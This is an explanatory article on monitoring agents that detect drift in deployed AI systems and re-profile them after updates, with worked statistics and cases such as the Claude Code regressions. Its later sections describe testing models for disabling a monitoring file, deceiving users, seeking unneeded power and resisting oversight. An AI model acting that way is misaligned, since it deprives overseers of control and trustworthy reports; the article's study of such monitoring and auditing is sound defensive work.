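# Monitoring agents that audit AI systems and re-profile them after updates

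## What these agents do and why deployed AI systems change

A monitoring agent is software that watches or tests a deployed AI system and acts on what it finds. Some follow fixed rules, such as "send an alert if the share of refusals doubles". Others use a language model to read logs, choose tests or write up findings. Companies want monitoring agents because an AI system that passed its tests before launch can behave differently a month later, often without any error message.

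Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant on a language model it rents from another company. The retailer writes the assistant's instructions and connects it to the order database and the refund tool. The provider then replaces the model with a newer version. The release notes list better Spanish, but they cannot cover the retailer's own use of the model. After the update, the assistant might stop asking for an order number before it issues a refund, write dates in a format the ticketing software can't read, or refuse questions about kitchen knives. The monitoring agent has to find such side effects, preferably before customers do, and work out which of the old test results still hold.

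### The vocabulary

A component is any part of an AI system that a monitoring agent audits: a model, a classifier that filters messages, a retrieval index (the searchable store of documents behind the assistant's answers), or an agent that calls tools. The harness is the software around a model: its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), tools, memory, caching and default settings. An update is any change to the model, its data or its harness that can change behaviour. Both a new model from the provider and a one-line edit to the retailer's system prompt are updates.

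A behaviour profile is a set of measurements of how one version of a component behaves on stated tests. The assistant's profile might show that it applied the refund rules correctly in 97 of 100 test cases and refused one legitimate question in 200. The agent compares current behaviour against a reference, which may be an old profile or a stretch of past data. Re-profiling means repeating some or all of the measurements and replacing the old profile.

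*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that each profile carry a validity interval and a machine-readable list of events that void it early. The list includes new access for the agent, the removal of a critical control, a new class of higher-consequence actions, new delegation paths between agents, and any model or harness change "that can alter tested behavior". That last condition is hard to apply because often nobody can tell which changes alter tested behaviour until somebody has run the tests.

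### Changes in the world

An AI system can start to fail although nobody has touched it. Write X for the inputs that reach the system and Y for the correct answers. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of input arrives, and P(Y | X) describes which answer is correct for a given input. If the joint distribution differs between two dates, at least one of the factors must have changed.

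Data drift is a change in P(X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic factors to make predictions about customers while its customer demographics shift. For the retailer, data drift might happen in the weeks after Christmas, with refund questions rising from 20% to 40% of messages. If the assistant gets 10% of refund questions wrong and 2% of everything else, its overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, even though it answers any given question as well as before.

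Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). Suppose the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 and nobody tells the assistant. A customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought three weeks ago. The right answer was yes last month but is now no. The questions and the assistant's answers look the same as before, so concept drift is the harder kind to detect without someone to supply correct answers.

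Writers disagree about what "concept drift" means. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) does the same, then separates "real" drift, in P(Y | X), from "virtual" drift, in P(X). *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) notes that practitioners disagree about the term. As a result, a product that advertises concept-drift alerts may detect only changes in the inputs. Here, "concept drift" means only a change in P(Y | X).

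The model and the harness enter through a third quantity. Write Q(a | x) for the probability that the system gives answer a to input x. The share of all answers that are a is then

P(a) = Σₓ P(x) · Q(a | x)

Behavioural drift is a change in Q, meaning that the system produces different outputs or actions on comparable inputs. A shift in the answers can come from P(x), because customers are asking different things, or from Q, because the system responds differently. Sending the same questions every week (a probe set) keeps x fixed, so any change in the answers beyond chance must come from Q. The formula does not include concept drift.

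In practice the ambiguity is worse, because data can break on the way to the model. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that predicts tumour response to chemotherapy, lists model updates, preprocessing changes and system errors alongside dataset shift as possible causes of drifting outputs. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers are about to leave. An alert fires because page visits from younger users have dropped. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed a database schema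 without telling anyone, in which case the data pipeline needs repair. The alert looks identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, the engineer needs error logs, the marketing calendar and market news, which the drift statistic doesn't include.

### Changes to the model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also improved on questions that require a chain of facts and answered sensitive questions less often, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code. The updates improved some behaviors and worsened others, which is a good reason to keep a profile with many measurements instead of a single score.

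*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. The provider can point such a name at a new version at any time. Doing so without notifying users is called a silent update, and customers cannot detect it from their own code.

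### Changes to the harness

In the best-documented recent case of a deployed AI system changing, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained in March and April 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, rather than to a new model.

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. Long waits had made the interface look frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
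- On March 26 it shipped an efficiency measure that was supposed to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final responses at 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

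Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce it at first, partly because staff were using different builds from the public, according to InfoQ (2026). An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but it is consistent with the symptoms she found.

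The model's programming interface (API) was unaffected throughout, so a monitoring agent that sent its test questions straight to the API would have recorded no change. Tests therefore have to go through the same harness that customers use. Even then, a test suite of short, fresh conversations would have missed the caching bug, which appeared only in sessions that had gone stale.

### Two meanings of "self-auditing"

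People use "self-auditing" for two different things. One is a system that audits its own components. *Mind the Metrics* (2025) sketches this as a pattern for future products, in which "autonomous monitor agents" follow the other agents in a running application. In one of its examples, a language model checks each new answer from the main model for invented facts. Fully autonomous versions were still experimental in mid-2025, but at least the recording part has since become more concrete. *$A^2E$* (2026), an auditing engine for agents, captures reasoning chains, model calls and tool use as the agent works, and does not rely on the agent's own description of what it did.

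The other meaning is a monitor that audits itself. The basic check is to run the monitor on a component that has not changed and count how often it reports a difference, which is called the null rate. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published something close to a null rate when they reported that the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Without such a figure, nobody can tell whether a 5% shift after an update is a real change or noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews studies of drifting language models, none of which states how small a change its measurements could detect.

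A company can easily audit every component every night without ever checking the monitor that does the auditing.

### Where the idea comes from

Monitoring a system for changes is an old practice. In an internal memo in May 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed the control chart, which plots a measurement of a manufacturing process over time, with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. Engineers investigate any point outside the limits. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a stable process still produces such a point about once in 370, so the rate of false alarms is known. Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to data streams, using detectors that track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Software engineering contributed the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop, part of the programme for self-managing computer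 systems that IBM began in 2001.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues modelled their "drift monitoring agent" on that loop. It is a small program, without a language model, that applies a statistical test to one hospital's predictions. The most recent agents are built on language models and can in principle read a trace or write a new test. These lines of work have stayed mostly separate, and no published system appears to combine them into one agent that detects an update, chooses what to retest, replaces the profile and checks its own error rate.

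### The state of practice in 2026

The broadest official survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a large one for NIST's AI Consortium. They report over 250 attendees in total, although the figures they list (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. They also reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. This method is good for finding out what practitioners worry about, but it does not test whether any monitoring technique works, and the literature reviewed predates the agents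 of 2026.

The survey sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies them to the retailer's assistant.

| Category | Question in the survey | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Are its refund answers still correct? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do replies still arrive in two seconds? |
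| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do customers understand that they are talking to software? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a customer talk it into a refund he is not due? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does it follow consumer law and the provider's terms? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does it leave some groups of customers worse off? |

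Re-profiling after an update falls mostly under the survey's functionality category. The survey lists detecting drift and degradation as a barrier there, along with the shortage of reliable correct answers to compare against. It also identifies gaps in baselines and in the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger action. Participants had difficulty keeping up with rapid vendor releases, and they had not settled how often to monitor or even how monitoring differs from an audit. Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology "nascent", and one participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

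Few published sources have tested monitoring in live production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 37 academic and the rest from practitioners and vendors. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The evidence on generative AI comes largely from outside the academic literature, and much of it consists of vendors' claims. The review also found that software already does most of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alerts and deciding how to respond.

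## How a monitoring agent works, step by step

A monitoring agent works in six steps. It registers a component once, then collects evidence about it, compares that evidence with a reference, diagnoses any difference, acts, and logs what it did. It repeats the last five steps for as long as the component is in use.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues designed a simple drift monitoring agent for hospitals. Several hospitals share one model, which estimates the probability that chemotherapy will clear a patient's breast tumour. Each hospital gets its own agent, because a new scanner at one site could distort the predictions there while barely changing the average across all sites. The agent's four stages (initialization, perception, reasoning and action) cover everything in the cycle except diagnosis. Rafael-Palou and colleagues have run the design only in simulation, with four agents and artificial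 drift.

### Registering the component

During initialization, an engineer specifies the model and hospital to monitor, the drift test to use, and the test's settings. The engineer also chooses whether the agent checks each prediction as it arrives or waits for a batch, how large the batch (the "window") should be, and how often to test. The drift test is a separate module, so a hospital can replace it without changing the rest of the agent.

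The retailer's support assistant needs a longer entry that lists the model version, system prompt, retrieval index and refund tool, and records which feeds which. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of this kind for future mobile networks, in which a language model supervises many small models that control the radio equipment. Each small model has a "capability manifest", a machine-readable list of the tasks it supports, its input and output types, the conditions it can handle and its recent measured performance. The Australian Government advises its agencies to set up a "control tower" for their AI agents, a central layer that can show which agents are running, their versions and their health.

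Registries are often incomplete. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce, and financial and industrial technology. Teams in only two of the seven groups kept a graph of how data flows from one processing step to the next. There can also be too few reference cases. The four sites in the hospital simulation had 171, 39, 14 and 11, and eleven patients are too few to establish what is normal for a hospital.

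### Collecting evidence

In the perception stage, the hospital agent collects the model's output probabilities until the window is full. It doesn't have to wait for patient outcomes, which doctors learn only after months of treatment. Without those outcomes, though, the agent can detect a change in the predictions but can't determine whether they have become less accurate.

The practitioners Leest and colleagues interviewed rely on similar evidence. Teams in six of the seven groups recorded statistics on predictions, teams in five on the model's inputs, and teams in four on outcomes such as conversion rates. Outcomes are hard to collect, partly because the system's own actions can hide them. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

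With a window of 20 patients, a hospital that treats 20 a week gets a result every week, while a hospital that treats one a week waits nearly five months. A smaller window gives quicker results, but they are noisier because each is based on fewer patients.

### Comparing with the reference

The agent compares the full window with the reference using a statistical test. The test produces a drift score, usually a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed), and a yes-or-no verdict. Rafael-Palou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so an agent at a hospital where nothing has changed should still raise an alarm on about one batch in 20.

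The verdict depends on the choice of reference. The agent can use the hospital's own earlier data, pooled data from all hospitals, or the first batch of live predictions. Rafael-Palou and colleagues also built a blend:

P_ref = λ · P_global + (1 − λ) · P_center

Here P_global is the distribution of predictions in the pooled data, P_center is the distribution at this hospital, and λ shrinks over time, so the blend gradually gives more weight to local data. The agent updates the blend only when it has found no drift. This keeps obvious faults out of the reference, but a decline too slow to raise an alarm can still enter it and be treated as normal.

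The agents then combine their verdicts into a severity score. Let N be the number of agents that watch the same model, and let dᵢ(t) be 1 if agent i reports drift at time t and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

S(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ dᵢ(t)

If three of four agents raise an alarm, S = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

A high score is useful because several agents rarely raise false alarms at the same time. If nothing had changed and the four agents were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 19% of rounds, but three or more would do so in only about one round in 2,000. A score of 0.75 therefore suggests a cause that the hospitals share, such as a new version of the model. A score of 0.25 could be due to a new scanner at one site or to chance.

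"Severity" is a slightly misleading name, though, because the score depends only on how many hospitals raise an alarm, not on the size of the drift or the harm it does. A complete failure of the model at one of the four hospitals gives a score of 0.25, while a small, harmless shift at all four could give a score of 1. Hospitals whose windows fill slowly will also report late, so a shared fault may never produce four alarms at once.

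### Diagnosing the cause

The hospital agent stops once it reaches a verdict, and most other systems do little more. Difficulty isolating the root cause across components was the most commonly reported problem, appearing in 31 of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. One reason is that most monitors cover only part of the system. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's planning and tool use, the servers, and the application with its business results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four.

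Partial coverage is a problem because a fault often shows first in a component downstream of the one that broke. Suppose an overnight job rebuilds the retailer's document index and drops the current returns policy, leaving last year's. The index still responds quickly to every query, the model reads the old policy correctly and writes a clear, polite answer, and the refund tool pays out as instructed. The number of refunds is the first measurement to change, two components away from the fault, and an agent that watches only the refund tool will look for the fault there.

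A tempting shortcut is to blame the first component that fails its own check. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, warn that this can mislead, because an upstream component can pass an incomplete check and still hand on a subtle error. Their method, which they applied to a rail inspection system made of several neural networks, alters an input in a way that shouldn't matter much, such as adding light noise to an image. It then checks, component by component, whether the outputs have stayed consistent. Over many such tests, each component gets a failure contribution score:

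FC = (failed tests in which the component broke its own rule) / (all failed tests)

A component that broke its rule in 30 of 50 failed tests scores 0.6. A score based on many tests is steadier than a result from a single trace, but it is still a correlation. The original problem also partly remains, because a component whose checks never fire scores zero even if its outputs do a lot of damage.

How far a fault spreads depends on how the components are connected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retrieval error, which in a pipeline may contaminate every later step. If a coordinating agent instead gives tasks to several workers, the error may stay with one worker, provided the coordinator checks the workers against independent evidence. But if the coordinator passes the same false premise to every worker, they may all agree on a wrong answer. A monitoring agent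 should therefore not treat agreement between components as independent confirmation.

Searching upstream doesn't always find the fault either. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent failures can appear late and need step-by-step tracing, but that user interface errors often came from the display code itself. Naveed and colleagues recommend attaching one identifier to each request and carrying it through every data transformation, model call and tool call. A monitoring agent could then combine the traces with a dependency map to rank the likely locations of the fault.

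### Interpreting the evidence with a language model

A rule-based agent is inexpensive to run and predictable, but it outputs a score and an alarm that a person has to interpret. An agent built on a language model can do some of the interpretation.

Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Engineering for Agents*, built such an agent, which they call CAMA. It leaves the detection to conventional tools and works from their output: drift scores, and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. CAMA keeps four memories. One holds its prompts and code, one the training data and the monitored model, one past test data and reports, and one the material for the current task. It writes a report in three steps:

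1. Refactor: ordinary code, with no calls to a language model, collects what the memories contain about each feature into one structured entry.
2. Break Down: the language model analyses each feature separately.
3. Compile: the language model merges the analyses into a report with recommendations.

In one example, CAMA monitored a model that predicts loan defaults. The borrower's age had a drift score of 0.0388, below the alarm threshold of 0.1, but its SHAP value had fallen from 0.0816 to 0.0535, moving age from the third most important feature to the fifth. CAMA reported no significant drift and recommended investigating why age now contributed less. This summary is easier to act on than a table of scores. However, the monitoring tools used only 100 samples, so the fall might be noise, and the report gives no margin of error.

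Bravo-Rocca and colleagues compared CAMA with six other ways of prompting a language model, on three synthetic datasets about loans, eligibility and chronic illness. GPT-4o wrote 39 multiple-choice questions per dataset and then answered them from each report, with "I don't know" as an option. For each language model, the table compares CAMA with the most accurate alternative. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and "I don't know" answers.

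| Language model | Method | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CAMA | 55.6% | 35.9% | 8.5% |
| | Best alternative | 27.4% | 69.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAMA | 90.6% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| | Best alternative | 46.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | CAMA | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| | Best alternative | 59.0% | 35.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CAMA | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
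| | Best alternative | 74.3% | 19.7% | 6.0% |

CAMA's main advantage is that its reports left far fewer questions unanswerable, but they also led to slightly more wrong answers. With Llama 3 70B, about 8% of the answers GPT-4o gave were wrong under either method.

Much of the gain also seems to come from ordinary code. In a test on the loan data with Llama 3 8B, Bravo-Rocca and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 88.3% to 20.5% without the Refactor step, to 23.1% without Break Down, and to 69.2% without Compile. So an engineer who wants better reports should probably start by organising the input.

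The evaluation is rather circular because GPT-4o generated the datasets, wrote the questions and graded the reports. These language models are also old by now, and newer ones might do better with any of the methods. More importantly, the study did not test whether the recommendations were right or whether they helped engineers make better decisions.

A language model can also add errors that a rule-based agent can't make. It may invent a cause or present a guess as a finding, and the wrong report will read as smoothly as a correct one. Asking the model to show its reasoning only partly helps. Ghassemi and colleagues treat such reasoning as useful for an audit but not as evidence of safety, because it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

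### Acting on the finding

When the hospital agent finds drift, it can notify people or trigger another service. Ghassemi and colleagues go further and define four automatic responses. The system tries the mildest first and escalates if the component doesn't recover. The table puts notification below these four responses.

| Response | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | A person receives an alert | Nobody reads it, or nobody knows what to do |
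| Recalibrate | The system updates the statistics it uses to scale inputs | The adjustment hides a broken data source |
| Retrain | The system fine-tunes the model on recent data | The model learns from corrupted data |
| Swap the model | The best match in the registry takes over | The substitute has faults of its own |
| Fall back to fixed rules | A simple safety policy takes over | The service is safe but worse |

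Ghassemi and colleagues tested the ladder on a single workstation with an emulated registry. When they injected drift, the system escalated from recalibration to a model swap and logged each rung. However, they emulated the drift detector by simply recording that a detection had occurred, and left the choice of test, threshold and window to a later deployment study. The trial therefore shows that the software can execute the ladder, but not how often a real detector would trigger it by mistake.

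A bigger problem is that the ladder orders responses by severity, when the right response depends on the cause. For example, after an unannounced change to a database schema, recalibration and retraining would both adapt the model to broken data. Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses usually run a predefined action without establishing the cause, and they call for a catalogue that matches causes to remedies. Their catalogue includes rolling back a deployment, which the ladder omits even though it is the obvious response to a bad update. Anthropic reversed two of its three Claude Code changes.

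*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether an agent that has drifted from its task should be rolled back to the step before the drift began or escalated to a human. The model is told to roll back if the agent has written nothing to the outside world since it drifted, and to escalate if it has written something irreversible or unrelated to the task. A refund that has already left the bank would therefore go to a human. An unwanted draft email would lead to a rollback only if the system doesn't count saving a draft as a write. The instructions don't cover a write that is both reversible and related to the task, so the model has to judge that case itself.

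Ghassemi and colleagues add several safeguards against bad decisions by the language model. Fixed code checks that each command stays within permitted ranges. The system then tries the command in a simplified simulation of the network, which took 85 milliseconds in their tests, and rejects any command the simulation can't validate in time. A human keeps final authority over high-impact actions such as replacing a component. The language model also stays out of the fast control loop, so the network keeps running if the model goes down.

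### Logging the result

A log entry should let someone else reconstruct the decision, so it should record the component's version, the evidence, the reference, the verdict, the action and who approved it. The hospital agent and the 6G design both keep logs, but the hospital design specifies that the agent stores its results when it detects drift. If it stores nothing when it detects none, nobody can later count the batches that passed without an alarm or check them for missed drift.

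Logs also affect later cycles. CAMA saves each finished report to the memory it reads at the start of the next run, which gives it a history to draw on. But if it identifies the wrong cause in one report, that mistake becomes part of the evidence for the next run.

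## How the behaviour of a model is profiled

A monitoring agent for the hospital model can use past predictions as its reference, because each prediction is one number. The retailer's assistant writes free text and issues refunds, so its monitoring agent needs a behaviour profile, with measurements specific enough to repeat after an update. Tests called fingerprints need fewer resources but show only that a model has changed, while a profile should also show how it changed.

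### Building a profile

To build a profile, the retailer chooses a set of probe questions, fixes the settings, asks each question more than once, scores the answers and stores everything.

The probe set might contain 300 questions from the retailer's logs and 200 rare ones that would be expensive to get wrong, such as a request to refund somebody else's order. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a permanent set, so that results are comparable over time, and on a fresh set that reflects how requests have shifted.

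An overall score can miss a large change in one kind of behaviour, so it helps to score each kind separately. While preparing *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan further trained (fine-tuned) a small model on bad medical advice, then asked it questions about seven kinds of behaviour. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But on questions about self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources and powers it doesn't need, the share fell by about 18 points.

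The settings include the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and whether the model reasons before it answers. The server can also affect the readings. Kaplan tested the same unmodified model on different server instances and got readings up to about 3 points apart.

Ordinary code can score some answers, such as whether the assistant called the refund tool. For the rest, the retailer probably needs a judge model, and it has to use the same judge for both versions, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the assistant. Improving the judge may not be worthwhile, though. When Kaplan's judge rescored 600 replies, it gave 98.5% of them the same label, and it contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in his main comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models answering differently each time, so extra questions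 would improve precision more than a better judge.

Finally, the retailer stores the raw replies with the date, the version and the full configuration. The date matters because profiles become outdated. Kaplan kept every reply, which let him rescore old answers on a seven-point scale.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the retailer has profiled two consecutive versions of its assistant, t and t+1. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for the difference between them:

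D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system receives, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the customer to a person or authorising a refund. The retailer estimates D as the share of its probes on which the two versions produce different types of outcome. If the type changes on 20 of 500 probes, the estimate is 4%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so somebody has to read the 20 cases.

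D misses any change in what the assistant tells people if the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version gave customers 30 days to return a kettle and the new one gives them 14, D counts the probe as unchanged because both versions answered. D also gives every change the same weight, so a new tendency to authorise refunds for strangers could change three probes out of 500 and barely affect D.

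One remedy for the first problem is to let g stand for the answer itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, with a measure they call mismatch. They extracted the final answer from each reply, ignored the wording around it, and counted how often the two versions gave different answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Accuracy hides most of this movement because it records only the net effect:

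change in accuracy = (share that went from wrong to right) − (share that went from right to wrong)

Mismatch adds those two shares together, along with the cases in which one wrong answer replaced another.

### Lost ability or changed habit?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went viral, largely as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. But Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

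Some of the biggest changes were in format. GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 easy programming problems, and the share that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, although it had been told to supply only the code. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the June figure rose to 70%, so the code itself had improved. Format probably also explains part of one large gain. GPT-4's score on questions that require a chain of facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, but in at least one case the March version had found the right answer and put it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

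Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capabilities stay the same. They mainly criticised the study's test of prime numbers, which in its first version used 500 numbers that were all prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On their account, neither version could do the task, and the apparent collapse in accuracy was a switch from one guess to the other.

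The current version of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March GPT-4 still scored 84% on these. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. This result may be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed all numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March GPT-4 could have identified the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

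A changed habit can do as much damage as a lost ability to a company that depends on the model. If the ticketing software can't read the assistant's reply, the customer doesn't get her refund. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes break products. The distinction matters more when the retailer decides what to do next, because a slightly different prompt may restore an old habit but can't restore a lost ability. So the profile should hold two scores for such tasks, one for the raw output and one for the output after cleaning.

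### The null rate

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model will sometimes give different answers to the same probe. If it gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no probe with probability q, two runs will give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% at q = 0.9. The null rate is the average of this probability over the whole probe set.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same opinion-survey questions twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. On the second asking, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed. With about 1,500 questions, chance can't explain a rate so far above the other two.

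Smaller differences are harder to judge. Suppose the retailer sends 500 probes to its assistant before and after an update. The null rate is 7%, and the two versions disagree on 9% of the probes.

- Expected disagreements with no change: 500 × 0.07 = 35
- Standard deviation: √(500 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 5.7
- Observed disagreements: 500 × 0.09 = 45
- Excess: (45 − 35) / 5.7 ≈ 1.75 standard deviations

An unchanged assistant would produce 45 or more disagreements about one time in 20. If the retailer ran this test every week, it would get two or three such results a year even without an update. The result is therefore weak evidence of change, which justifies running more probes but probably not rolling back the update. With 2,000 probes, the same 9% disagreement rate would be 3.5 standard deviations above the expected figure, and chance would be a poor explanation.

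The calculation assumes that the probes are independent, but rewordings of the same question are correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If it also tripled the variance for the retailer's probes, the standard deviation would be about 9.9 and the excess would be only one standard deviation.

It also assumes that the retailer knows the null rate exactly. If the 7% comes from a single rerun of the same 500 probes, it has sampling error too, and the excess shrinks to roughly 1.2 standard deviations. The null rate can also change with the update, as GPT-3.5's did. The retailer should therefore run both versions twice, if the provider still offers the old one.

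### The smallest change a profile can detect

Kaplan's instrument uses a different statistic from D. It takes the share of acceptable answers from one version and subtracts the share from another. Random flips in opposite directions cancel out, so an unchanged model should score about zero instead of 7%.

Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without extra training on good or bad advice. The questions covered self-interest (30 questions), acceptance of human oversight (30) and harmful requests (35). Each question in the first two groups came in six wordings. He calculated his margins of error by resampling whole questions, so that the six wordings of a question didn't count as independent evidence.

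For the null test, every model answered every probe twice. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one configuration for oversight and in none for harmful requests. The instrument therefore produced false alarms about as often as its margins of error implied.

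Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, and found it to be 2.8 standard errors.

| Model and questions | Smallest detectable drift |
|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning on, self-interest | about 3 points |
| Qwen with reasoning off, or Llama, self-interest | about 6.5 to 11 points |
| Either model, harmful requests | about 11 to 23 points |

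The first two rows differ mostly because the models have different baseline rates of acceptable answers. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little. Llama gave it about 63% of the time, which leaves much more room for random variation. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, so to get from 8 points to 4, the retailer would need 120 questions instead of 30.

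When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. This limit applies only to the settings he used. A Qwen model trained on a set that was three-quarters bad medical advice stayed within 3 points of one trained only on good advice when reasoning was on, but the two differed by 30 points on the same questions when it was off. A company that sometimes turns reasoning off to save money should profile its assistant in both settings.

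The study has several limits. Both models are small, Kaplan caused the drift himself by fine-tuning, and he did not test any provider's updates. He also decided which answers counted as acceptable.

### Audits that adapt to the answers

A fixed probe set can reveal only the behaviour its questions touch on. An auditing agent can follow up on a suspicious answer, as a human investigator would. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a widely used open-source tool of this kind, which involves three models:

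1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in plain language, for example to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether an AI system disables a monitoring file.
2. The auditor model invents the setting, plays the users and simulates the tools. It holds a conversation with the target (the model under test), and can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
3. The judge model picks out key passages from the transcript and scores it on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
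4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the instructions.

In the first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, partly to dilute any bias, and each target received 2,775 scores. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

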